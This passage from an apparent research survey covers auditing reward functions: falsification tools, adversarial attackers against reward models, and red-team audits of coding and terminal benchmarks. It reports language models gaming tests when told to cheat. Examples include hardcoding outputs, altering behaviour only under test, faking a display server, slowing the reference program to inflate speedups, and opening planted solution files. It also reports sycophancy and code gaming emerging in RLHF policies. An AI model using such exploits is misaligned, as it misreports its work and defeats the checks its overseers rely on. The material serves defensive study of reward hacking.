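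To separate the two contributions, the team would have to run the same annealing algorithm without the hints, and the competition doesn't include this comparison. The figures therefore measure an engineer and a search working together, which may be what a designer wants to know in practice. Someone auditing a reward function should tell the search which parts look weak, but finding a suspected exploit this way is little evidence that the search would find one nobody suspects.

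### CRLFal: learning from partial runs

CRLFal, new in 2026, trains a reinforcement learning agent to violate the requirement. At each step, the agent chooses an input for the next stretch of time, and the simulator runs for that stretch. A monitoring program then calculates how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation, and this number is the agent's reward for the step. The agent therefore gets feedback throughout the run about which of its choices helped, while other tools usually get one number from a complete run.

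CRLFal's training seems to matter most on requirements such as CC4, where many choices have to work together. CRLFal violated CC4 in eight of ten searches, although its team allowed only 100 simulations per search instead of 1,500. The team entered it only for the 16 requirements on the transmission and the cars, so its success rate may not carry over to the condenser or the synthetic problems. On an easy requirement, the training can be wasted effort. CRLFal needed 13 simulations on average to violate AT53, while random sampling needed 1.5.

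### Language models as falsifiers

LLM-Falsifier, a tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, prompts a language model for one input at a time. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the signals, and the results of the last ten simulations. For each simulation, it also gives the moment that determined the robustness and the output at that moment. The prompt can therefore show that the speed peaked at 119.6 after 20 seconds, not just that the margin was 0.4.

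In a comparison with the 2025 competition results on 21 requirements, using free-form inputs, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14, including two ties. The ranking was based on the number of successful searches, with the mean number of simulations as the tiebreaker. On six requirements, LLM-Falsifier found a violation with its first simulation in all ten searches.

The ranking doesn't show how often LLM-Falsifier missed violations. It succeeded in 156 of its 210 searches and never violated four of the requirements: AT51, AT54, the steam condenser requirement and a more lenient, harder-to-violate version of a magnet controller requirement. FReaK succeeded in all 210. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM-Falsifier, which stopped after 100 simulations to save money, but FReaK needed fewer than ten on average for AT51 and AT54. For an audit, missing violations in about a quarter of searches is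 a more serious weakness than needing a few extra simulations.

In 2026, ForeSee violated one of the fuel-controller requirements on its first simulation in all ten searches, while random sampling needed about 25 simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues consider first-try success nearly impossible for a purely numerical method, because it has no information before the first simulation. But an optimizer that always starts from the same input will succeed on its first simulation every time if that input violates the requirement.

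The language model may well have seen the problems in training, because researchers have published the competition's models, requirements and results for years. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss this. They attribute the success to the signal names. They also quote a different, open model's reasoning that AT1 needs high throttle and low brake, but caution that it isn't direct evidence of how the main model reasons.

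Their experiments with shorter prompts help a little in choosing between the two explanations. When they gave a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, only numbered inputs with their ranges and the robustness of earlier runs, it needed 25.2 simulations on average for AT1 and failed in one of ten searches. With the signal names and the requirement, it needed 1.4 on average and always succeeded. Both explanations predict this improvement, since the names could help the model reason about a car or recognise the benchmark.

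Neither explanation fits NNx, a magnet-controller requirement that was another of the six first-try successes. GPT-5-nano violated it on the first simulation in all ten searches, even without names. FReaK, the only 2025 tool to violate it with free-form inputs, needed 192 simulations on average. Perhaps a very regular input, such as a constant one, violates the requirement and optimizers rarely try it. The experimenters' setup might also have differed from the competition's.

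Information about meaning can also worsen a model's search. On CC5, another requirement on the line of cars, the names and the formula reduced GPT-5-nano's successes from ten to five. GLLMPro, the competition entry that uses GPT-5, needed an average of 161 simulations for AT54 in the fixed format, more than three times as many as random sampling needed.

A better test of whether the model is recalling answers would keep the physics but change the numbers, or swap the signal names so that the remembered answer is wrong. The synthetic problems would also help, because they are recent and have meaningless signal names, but LLM-Falsifier's experiments didn't include them. Its results are good evidence that a language model can quickly find violations on familiar machines with informative signal names, but weaker evidence that it could do the same for a reward function it has never seen.

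### Searches beside verifiers

ARCH-COMP mostly puts falsifiers and verifiers in separate categories. Its category for neural-network controllers is for tools that try to prove requirements. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest edition of that category. In 2025, five tools worked on its 12 problems, and none of them competed in the falsification category. One tool modelled the problems differently from the others, which led to different results on two of them.

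The two kinds of tool still share methods. FReaK computes the reachable states of its simplified model with CORA, one of the five verifiers, and uses the result to choose where to search. The result can't prove anything about the real system, because the simplified model is only an approximation.

The nearest thing to a comparison on the same tasks is VNN-COMP, a competition for verifying neural networks without a physical system attached. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its latest edition. A tool can prove the requirement, produce a counterexample or leave the task undecided. In the falsification category, by contrast, if no tool finds a violation, the requirement stays open, as SB2 has.

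The organizers of VNN-COMP found that some counterexamples violated a requirement on one computer but not on another, because small numerical differences changed the result. They calculated the scores with and without a small tolerance for such differences, and the rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place. A reward audit can face the same problem when a run earns almost exactly the threshold c, so the designer should replay such a run on the training hardware.

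### From machines to reward functions

The competition's success rates probably overstate how well a search would do in a reward audit. In the competition, a search has to choose between 3 numbers (for the jet) and 40 (for the line of cars), while an agent's action sequence can contain thousands. Code and text are harder still because they can't be adjusted gradually. A search can raise the throttle slightly and see whether the speed approaches the limit, but changing one word in a program may break it or make no difference. Such changes give CMA-ES and Nelder-Mead little guidance, while a language model can still propose a plausible next attempt.

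Nearly all of the competition's requirements have a known violation, because a benchmark that no tool can solve is of little use for comparing tools. The results therefore estimate how often a search finds a fault that exists, not how often reward functions have one.

Search methods also differ in how long each attempt takes. With its strongest model, LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission, which is worthwhile if each simulation takes minutes. But if the reward is a short program that scores an answer in a millisecond, random sampling could try about 80,000 answers in the same time. For such a reward function, a designer should probably run random sampling first and use the language model for exploits that random sampling is unlikely to find.

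A falsifier in the competition can stop at its first counterexample. Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, argue that several different counterexamples help engineers find the cause of a fault. Their tool, WOGAN, trains a neural network to generate many inputs with low robustness. On several standard problems, its inputs were typically as varied as random ones but came much closer to violating the requirement. A reward designer has even more reason to keep searching, because a policy that can no longer use the first exploit may learn another.

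## Adversaries trained to exploit a reward

An attacker can be a reinforcement learning agent, like CRLFal in the competition. This suits reward audits because training such an attacker resembles the training run whose exploits the designer wants to predict.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe how to train an agent to find the likeliest way for a system to fail. The agent controls the system's surroundings in a simulator. At each step it sees the state s and chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or another driver's swerve. A probability model p(x | s), which comes from data or expert knowledge, describes how likely each disturbance is. The agent's objective is to

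maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …, provided that the run ends in a failure

Likelihood matters because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any controller to avoid the crash.

The agent's reward has three parts:

- at each step before the end, log p(x | s)
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run that doesn't fail, minus the miss distance, such as how far apart two aircraft stayed

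Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A crash that takes ten disturbances of probability 0.5 has a total log probability of −6.9. A crash that takes nine disturbances of probability 0.9 and one event of probability 0.001 has a total of −7.9, so the agent chooses the first crash.

The bonus has to be large enough to make a crash score higher than a near miss. Suppose an uneventful run has a total of −2 and misses a collision by 0.1, so it scores −2.1. Without a bonus, this run scores higher than the more likely crash, and the agent learns to produce near misses. With any bonus above 4.8, the crash scores higher. The attacker's reward function can therefore go wrong in the same way as the reward functions it is meant to test.

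Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, and reported the near-collisions to its developers. The agent couldn't see the software's internal state, so it chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. A tree search could replay the same seeds to return to an earlier point in the simulation and continue from there. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network as the attacker, found likelier failures than tree search and did so more efficiently.

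Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for a failure that occurs in only one. After repairing a reward function, a designer could use it to look for exploits that the repair introduced.

### Putting the reward on trial

In stress testing, as Corso and colleagues define it, the system and environment are fixed, and the attacker can influence them only through disturbances. In a reward audit, the attacker controls something different.

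| | Stress testing | Reward audit |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls | wind, sensor noise, other vehicles | the agent's actions |
| The component on trial | the controller | the reward function |
| A failure is | a collision | high reward for a failed task |
| The miss distance is | the closest approach | the audit robustness |
| The likelihood comes from | a model of the surroundings | the starting policy |

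The likelihood term also has a different meaning in an audit. Because training can make a rare exploit common, the term measures how easily the policy could find an exploit during training, not how often the trained policy will use it.

### Search traces as a reference

Tappler et al. used search to test agents already trained to play Super Mario Bros. A depth-first search tried actions until it completed a level, backing up whenever Mario died. It produced one action sequence that completes the level and a list of boundary states, where one wrong move makes death unavoidable.

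Tappler et al. placed trained agents in these states and let them play for 40 steps. The agent with the largest set of moves died in about 38 percent of the tests. An agent that could only run and jump to the right died in 10 percent.

A genetic algorithm then altered and recombined the successful sequence over 50 generations, favouring sequences that earned reward and reached new states. The rewards of these sequences served as a benchmark, since nobody knew the highest reward an agent could earn. When agents took over near the start of a sequence, only the well-trained run-and-jump agent beat this benchmark. The searches took from a few minutes to a few hours on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a cluster.

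In a reward audit, the depth-first search could supply the intended run that sets the threshold c. Tappler et al. didn't look for reward exploits, because they treated positive reward as a measure of progress through the level. But they suggested that the penalty for losing a life may have been too small to make the agent with the most moves play safely, and that their tests could therefore reveal faults in a reward function.

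They planned to fuzz whole policies next. The 2024 work on AI-enabled control systems similarly searches over small linear controllers. Other researchers have since trained attackers against the reward itself.

### Attackers against reward models

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer people preferred, then train the language model, called the policy, to earn high scores. They usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. Like the likelihood term in stress testing, this penalty discourages behaviour that the starting policy would rarely produce.

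Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker, Adv-RM, against one reward model while using another as a check. If an answer scores above the starting policy's average on the target model, the attacker earns

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the other model's score and λ is usually above 1. The attacker therefore looks for answers that only the target rates highly, much as differential stress testing looks for failures in only one system.

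The Adv-RM experiments used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement and trained smaller target models on its preferences. Under their strict criterion, an exploit had to score above average on the target model and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the large one. Adv-RM found an exploit for every test prompt. An ordinary RLHF run found one for only 1.3 percent of prompts, even when continued for three times the best number of steps.

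Training reward models against such exploits still helped. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the exploits to the reward model's training data as rejected answers, and after two rounds the attack stopped working. RLHF could then run for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that adversarially trained reward models produced policies that a language-model judge preferred and that drifted less from the starting policy. Repairing a reward model can apparently prevent exploits beyond those an attacker found.

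Adv-RM tends to miss exploits that both models score highly. With λ = 2, an answer that scores 3 on both models gives the attacker a reward of −3, while one that scores 3 on the target and −1 on the other gives a reward of 5. Two models trained on similar data may well share errors.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker called TOMPA with no KL penalty. TOMPA writes text, a fixed rule replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with another, and the reward model scores the resulting gibberish. Against a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2, all 800 test answers from one version of the attack outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, averaging 43.8 points compared with 17.5. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, so plain random sampling would have missed the fault.

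Ordinary training would probably not reach this gibberish either. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a 2,000-token answer a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that always produced this answer would have a KL divergence of 2,000 × ln 1,000, or about 13,800. With β at 0.05, it would gain 26 points but lose 690 to the KL penalty. Repetition makes the gibberish more predictable, which lowers the penalty, but the penalty would have to be more than 25 times smaller for the exploit to yield a net gain.

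### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, keep their attacker closer to ordinary training. Their Hacker starts from the same policy as the main run and learns with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It maximizes

R + 0.5 log A − 0.1 × KL divergence

where R is the score from a frozen reward model. A second network, the Auditor, supplies A, its estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. An answer with A = 0.9 loses only 0.05 points, while one with A = 0.1 loses 1.15, so the Hacker learns to find exploits that the Auditor doesn't recognise.

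The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of the text. It learns from answers that people preferred, as examples of genuine quality, and from suspicious Hacker answers. An answer counts as suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer but its activations differ from the rejected answer's in another direction than the preferred answer's do. This label comes from the reward model itself, so Beigi and colleagues needed separate checks to measure exploitation:

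- **Sycophancy:** whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees
- **Length bias:** the length of summaries, along with their overlap with a reference summary
- **Code gaming:** GPT-4's judgement of whether a program games the visible tests, for example by hardcoding outputs, along with results on hidden tests

After training the Hacker and the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues froze the Auditor and used its score, A, to scale the policy's reward, R, in the main run. The policy received R × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. At γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, while one with A = 0.21 keeps 4 percent. This works only for positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward would reduce the penalty for a suspected exploit.

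They tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Policy | Sycophancy (%) | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before RLHF | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| ordinary PPO | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
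| reward model repaired with Hacker answers | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The Hacker's answers were somewhat more useful for repair than Adv-RM's, and gating the reward helped more than repairing it. Code gaming still rose to almost five times its starting rate, so the policy kept finding exploits that the Auditor didn't suppress enough.

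The Auditor's accuracy depends on the test. On high-reward answers, it misclassified between 4 and 9 percent of each kind, genuine answers and exploits. But when asked to rank a genuine answer above an exploit, it succeeded only 82 percent of the time on average. If both tests had used the same answers, error rates that low would imply a ranking accuracy of at least 85 percent, so the two results must come from different sets of answers. A designer should probably expect more mistakes than the first test found.

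With the objective above, 71 percent of the Hacker's answers were verified exploits. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on the gated reward instead, the share fell to 44 percent, because that reward also gives high scores to good answers.

Exploitation spread between tasks. When a Hacker trained only on code gaming, its sycophancy rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing rewarded it for sycophancy. An audit that checks only the task an attacker trained on could miss exploitation that spreads to other tasks.

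### Steering text with the reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, avoid training the attacker by reinforcement learning. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to steer the text as a language model writes it. To find bad answers that score well, they first train a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to give bad answers. At each step, REFORM takes this model's five likeliest next tokens and picks the one that maximizes

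reward of the text so far + α × log probability of the token

The second term keeps the text readable. A 200-token answer requires 1,000 scores from the reward model, which is far less computation than a training run. REFORM also runs the reverse search, for good answers that score badly.

Pathmanathan and Huang used two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, Anthropic HH (42,537 training pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (75,077). Using 512 test examples from each, they compared REFORM with random text changes and with prompts asking a language model to change particular attributes. A bad answer counted as wrongly scored if it outscored the dataset's preferred answer. Gemini, another language model, judged whether the generated answers were still as harmful or harmless as intended.

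REFORM was better than the baselines at finding good answers that scored badly, but only about as good at finding bad answers that scored well, which are the ones a policy could exploit. It found more of these when allowed ten candidate tokens instead of five, but the text was less readable.

The comparison with a preferred answer also depends on the quality of the dataset. In one example, a misspelled answer about stealing personal data scored 6.0 and the preferred answer scored 3.4. The reward model's ranking was wrong according to the labels, but the preferred answer also explained how to steal data.

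Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the reward model with corrected examples based on 5 percent of the original pairs. On average, the retrained model was more robust to four kinds of altered text, including misspellings and padding, although it did slightly worse with capitalised words. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on Anthropic HH and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails. With 512 examples, differences this small could be due to chance.

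### How closely should an attacker imitate training?

The attacker that best reproduces the main run would use the same starting policy, algorithm and reward. The Hacker comes fairly close. After training on all three tasks, it was sycophantic in 68.9 percent of cases and gamed 59.7 percent of code tasks, compared with 72.4 and 61.3 percent for ordinary PPO.

But a rehearsal takes about as much computation as the main run. Beigi and colleagues report a training time of about 72 hours on eight A40 graphics processors, for fairly small models. An exploit that the starting policy almost never produces will also usually be absent from both runs. If the main run then finds it by chance, the clean rehearsal will have given false confidence. Suppose an exploit takes hold in one training run out of four. A single rehearsal misses it 75 percent of the time, and it takes 11 rehearsals to have a 95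 percent chance of seeing it.

A shorter rehearsal saves money but can miss exploits that appear late. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, code gaming appeared early and abruptly, while sycophancy began to harm true performance only after long training.

An attacker that works differently from training can avoid these blind spots, and it often takes less compute, because search on a laptop, REFORM's guided text generation and prompted language models don't need a reinforcement learning run. But a larger share of the exploits they find may be ones that training would never reach, and repairing those can make the reward less accurate.

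However, methods closer to ordinary training don't always take more compute. TOMPA is far from ordinary training but still needs a reinforcement learning run, while sampling from the starting policy stays close to training and takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5 percent of the responses in one of their training runs, and found every type of exploit that could win in their experiment. But they had planted these exploits at rates of 0.3 to 4 percent and knew what to look for. A sample of that size would usually miss a much rarer exploit.

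A designer can adjust how closely an attacker resembles training by changing its KL penalty. When Beigi and colleagues halved the Hacker's penalty, allowing it to stray further, code gaming in the final policy rose from 18.4 to 22.8 percent. With the penalty doubled, it was 18.8 percent. The Auditor may have learned less from the looser Hacker about the exploits that training reaches, although these results come from only three random seeds. For a new reward function, it seems sensible to start with several kinds of attackers that need little compute, fix what they find, and then run the full rehearsal on the repaired version.

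## Audits of coding environments: how the exploits found depend on the attacker

A language model can attack a reward function without being trained to do so if someone asks it to cheat. Researchers have mostly tried this on coding tasks, where the reward function is a test suite. In each task, an agent receives a software project and an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature. The agent edits the code, and its edits, called a patch, earn the reward if the tests pass. Many tasks also include a reference fix, a patch known to be correct, which an auditor can use in the correctness check.

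### An audit of 49 repair tasks

Rajan audited 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects, the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django. The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests that a fix must make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the answer to avoid. It could propose up to three patches per task. Of its 127 patches, 25 passed the tests, across 14 tasks.

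A passing patch may be a good fix, so Rajan compared each one with the reference fix. First, a program compared the changed lines, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. Five patches matched the reference fix, and on three tasks they were the only patches that passed. For the other 20 patches, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script for each task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference fix, dropped any input whose results differed between the runs, and then ran it on each patch. Eighteen of the 20 patches behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. They covered 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent. Without the comparison, the figure would have been 28.6 percent.

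Some of these patches are plainly exploits. The patch for a Django issue about web responses containing a memoryview, a type of binary data, passes the test by returning the text "memoryview" whatever the data contains. An Astropy patch checks which functions are running and changes its behaviour only inside two particular tests.

In other cases, the difference from the reference is harder to judge because a bug can have several valid fixes. The rate falls from 22.4 to 8.2 percent if a task counts only when the difference appears on an input that the issue describes. A person who read the patches labelled at least one as an exploit in 16.3 percent of the tasks.

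### A stronger attacker, and one with less information

Rajan gave the newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same prompt and also ran it without the excerpt from the reference fix. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks exploited | Difference on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

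The tests were the same in every row, yet the exploit rates differed. An exploit rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker, including what the attacker could see and how often it tried. Repeating an identical attack can also find more exploits. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs with the excerpt, but 35 different tasks in total, so each run missed at least six.

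Hiding the reference fix also made the correctness check more important. Of the 91 patches that passed the tests without the excerpt, 28 (31 percent) were the reference fix, compared with 4 percent with the excerpt. The attacker sometimes described its patch as the true fix, even though its instructions were to cheat. When a bug needs only a small change, the correct fix may be the easiest way to pass the tests. Sonnet 5.5 may also have remembered some fixes, since SWE-bench Verified is public.

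The 32.0 percent figure is probably more relevant to training, because a policy doesn't see the reference fix. But a policy makes many more than three attempts at a task, so it could find exploits that this attacker missed.

Ray's fuzzing experiments give a simpler example of how the number of exploits found depends on the search. Ray reworded wrong answers and counted one as an exploit if the faulty reward program accepted it and the strict version rejected it. This was true of about 51 percent of the arithmetic answers, 89 percent of the tool commands and 53 percent of the Python functions. Ray then kept the exploits and generated variations of them. After one round, the figure was 100 percent for all three, although the reward programs hadn't changed.

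### Nearly two thousand terminal tasks

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. In each task, an agent types commands into a computer, for example to configure a server or train a small model, and a test script checks the result. The attackers, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, found exploits in 323 of the tasks, or 16 percent. Each attacker saw the task description but not the test script, and was asked to pass without doing the task.

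One task asks the agent to install a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The attackers found three ways to pass without doing this. One was to build empty software packages with the required names, another was to start a dummy process that looked like the display server, and the third was to replace the program that lists resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. Fixing one of these gaps would leave the other two open.

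*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage search. The first stage took more than 40,000 attempts and produced 395 candidate tasks, which the second attacked more thoroughly. A language model judged whether each successful run had cheated or done the task. On the tasks that remained, Claude Opus 4.6 did the task properly in 42 percent of its runs, despite being asked to cheat, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 2 percent. An auditor who counted every pass as an exploit would therefore have overcounted far more with Claude than with Gemini.

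The number of exploitable tasks also depends on how they are counted. Bercovich and colleagues report 3,632 successful attacks on 331 tasks, and Zhong and colleagues report the same number of attacks on 323. A follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, again reports 3,632 attacks, but on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22 percent). For the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. If the attacks are the same, the increase presumably comes from how the researchers matched attacks to tasks, since several of these benchmarks share tasks.

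### Blind attackers and attackers that read the tests

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and two newer models to attack the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, varying how much information the attackers had. Blind attackers saw only what an ordinary agent sees. Hinted attackers also received descriptions of publicly known exploits, and a third kind could read the test code. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded, before any repairs.

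| Attacker | Blind | Hinted | Reads the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |

The same test scripts therefore look mostly sound or completely broken, depending on the attacker. Reading the tests also removed most of the difference between the models. Gemini exploited far fewer tasks than Opus when neither could see the test code, but nearly every task once it could read it.

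Hints can mislead an attacker, as they seem to have misled ATheNA in the falsification contest. Gemini exploited 91.0 percent of 155 tasks from SETA, an automatically generated benchmark, without hints and 73.5 percent with them.

Blind attackers are very unlikely to find some exploits. KernelBench rewards fast programs for graphics processors, and calculates the speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by the agent's. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, an attacker that had read the test code raised this ratio by slowing down the reference program, and scored a speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers with the code used this exploit twice, but it appeared in none of the 49 blind attempts.

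An auditor should usually let the attacker read the tests, even if the policy won't be able to. Training gives the policy feedback on thousands of attempts, which may eventually reveal a gap that a few blind attacks miss. However, some exploits found by reading the tests may be too obscure for the policy ever to reach.

### Wrong fixes in data already used for training

All these attackers had instructions to cheat. Rajan examined 5,016 recorded runs used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, to see what tests reward when nobody asks for exploits. The developers had kept each run because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as a reward, although the model learned by imitating the runs, not by reinforcement learning.

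Rajan took one run per task from 12 projects, left out patches identical to the reference fix, and got a usable comparison for 873 patches. In 169 cases (19.4 percent), the patch behaved differently from the reference on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these cases and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9 percent of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

A second reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed on 56 of the 60 but called another 32 wrong. The share is 6.4 percent counting only the patches both reviewers called wrong, and 10.5 percent counting those that either did. No person labelled any of the cases, and the reviewers belong to the same family of models, so they may share mistakes. The reference fix isn't always a reliable guide either, since in 15 of the harmless cases the trained patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

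Some of the wrong fixes would look like deliberate cheating if an attacker had written them. One patch recognises the random numbers the tests use and returns answers from a stored table. Another loads only 400 of the 589 components it should make available.

The rate varies between datasets. With similar methods, Rajan found wrong fixes in 5.4 percent of 485 runs from R2E-Gym and 2.3 percent of 384 from Open-SWE-Traces, two other public collections. These figures are much lower than the attack rates on SWE-bench Verified, as expected from agents mostly trying to do the task. They also measure the share of passing patches that are wrong, not the share of tasks that can be exploited, so a task with an exploit can still contribute a correct patch.

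### Why higher pass rates don't validate the audit

Rajan also checked whether other coding agents do better on the tasks that the audit marks as exploitable. SWE-bench publishes which tasks each submitted agent passed. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 exploited in its first run, 134 agents had pass rates 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Of the 134 agents, 130 did better on the exploited tasks. This seems to confirm the audit's finding that these tasks have weak tests.

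But to exploit a task, the attacker must first write a patch that passes the tests. Sonnet 5.5 couldn't do this for 17 of the 49 tasks, and other agents would probably find many of those hard too. Of the 32 tasks it could pass, 28 were exploitable, so comparing exploitable tasks with the rest is almost the same as comparing the tasks it could pass with those it couldn't. When Rajan marked all 32 passable tasks, the gap was 27.1 points. When Rajan marked tasks at random but kept the number of passable ones the same, about 9 percent of the selections produced a gap at least as large as the original.

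The gap can be misleading. The first attacker's 14 supposedly exploitable tasks had a gap of 14.1 points, but only the reference fix had passed on three of them. Removing those three reduced the gap to 7.6 points, so correcting the audit weakened the apparent confirmation.

There is some evidence that weak tests also raise pass rates. Only 1.4 percent of comparable random selections of tasks had as large a gap in pass rates as the 29 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 exploited in at least two of its three runs. However, Sonnet 5.5 exploited 35 of the 39 tasks it could pass in any run, leaving only four passable tasks for comparison.

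### Search methods, checks and costs

The audits differ in how they search and in what they accept as proof of an exploit.

| Audit | Search | Correctness check | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, repair tasks | a language model writes patches | runs each patch beside the reference fix | $14.36 for three attacker runs and the checks |
| Zhong and colleagues, terminal tasks | agents try to cheat in the environment | a language model judges each run | about $5,000 for later repairs and tests, excluding the audit |
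| Ray, reward programs | templates generate wrong answers | a stricter version of the program | no graphics processor or cloud service |

Running code beside a reference fix gives the most direct evidence, but it needs a reference and inputs on which the two behave differently. A judge can handle tasks with many possible outcomes, such as a configured server. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no errors. If those tasks were a random sample, the share of false alarms would be below about 6 percent with 95 percent confidence.

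The judge may be less reliable when the agent doesn't reveal its intentions. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score recorded runs for signs of cheating. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest runs, it caught 82 percent of exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44 percent when it could read only the commands and their results.

Judges also make mistakes when predicting what code will do. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits and a judge decide whether each test worked. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the code, 31 were correct. In one version of the experiment, the judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

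Ray's method needs the least computing power and can find exploits quickly. When Ray sampled from a fixed set of right and wrong answers, finding an exploit of the faulty arithmetic program took at most two queries in 94 of 100 trials and at most four in the rest. But Ray had written the answers to target the planted faults, so the experiment doesn't show how many queries it would take to find an unexpected fault.

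Simple changes to correct answers can also expose faults that a language model misses. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values. Five graders still accepted clearly wrong outputs. One gave full reward when every predicted location was "not a number", because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum value. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had exploited none of these five tasks with single attacks. An hour-long attack by an agent using the same model also failed on the four tasks it finished. A designer who has reference outputs should probably try such changes before paying to run a model as an attacker.

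### Planted exploits and miss rates

An auditor who plants exploits in a task knows they are there and can count the ones an attacker misses. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in text-based games. They gave the agent a simulated file system and planted exploits such as a bug in the game's code or a hidden file containing the solution. A program recorded every use of a planted exploit, so no judge was needed.

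In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 terminal tasks. They placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded any access to those files. With no warning against cheating, GPT-5.6-Sol opened them in 34.5 percent of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. After a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, GPT's rate fell to 15.9 percent and GLM's to 25.0 percent, while Gemini's rose to 59.8 percent.

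These figures can't be converted directly into miss rates, because an agent that leaves the folder alone may have failed to find it or may have decided not to use it. Opening a file also doesn't prove that the agent failed the task. To measure misses, the experimenters would have to tell the agents to look for exploits and then count the planted ones the agents didn't find. Even then, results for one kind of exploit may not carry over to another. Among four models that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task description.

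For now, the better estimates of how often attackers miss exploits come from tasks that another attacker has exploited. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 exploited all 102 Terminal-Bench tasks when it could read the tests. When attackers were blind to the tests, Opus therefore missed 12.7 percent of the exploitable tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol missed 31.4 percent and Gemini missed 62.7 percent. These rates depend on a language model's judgement of whether each attack was a real exploit.

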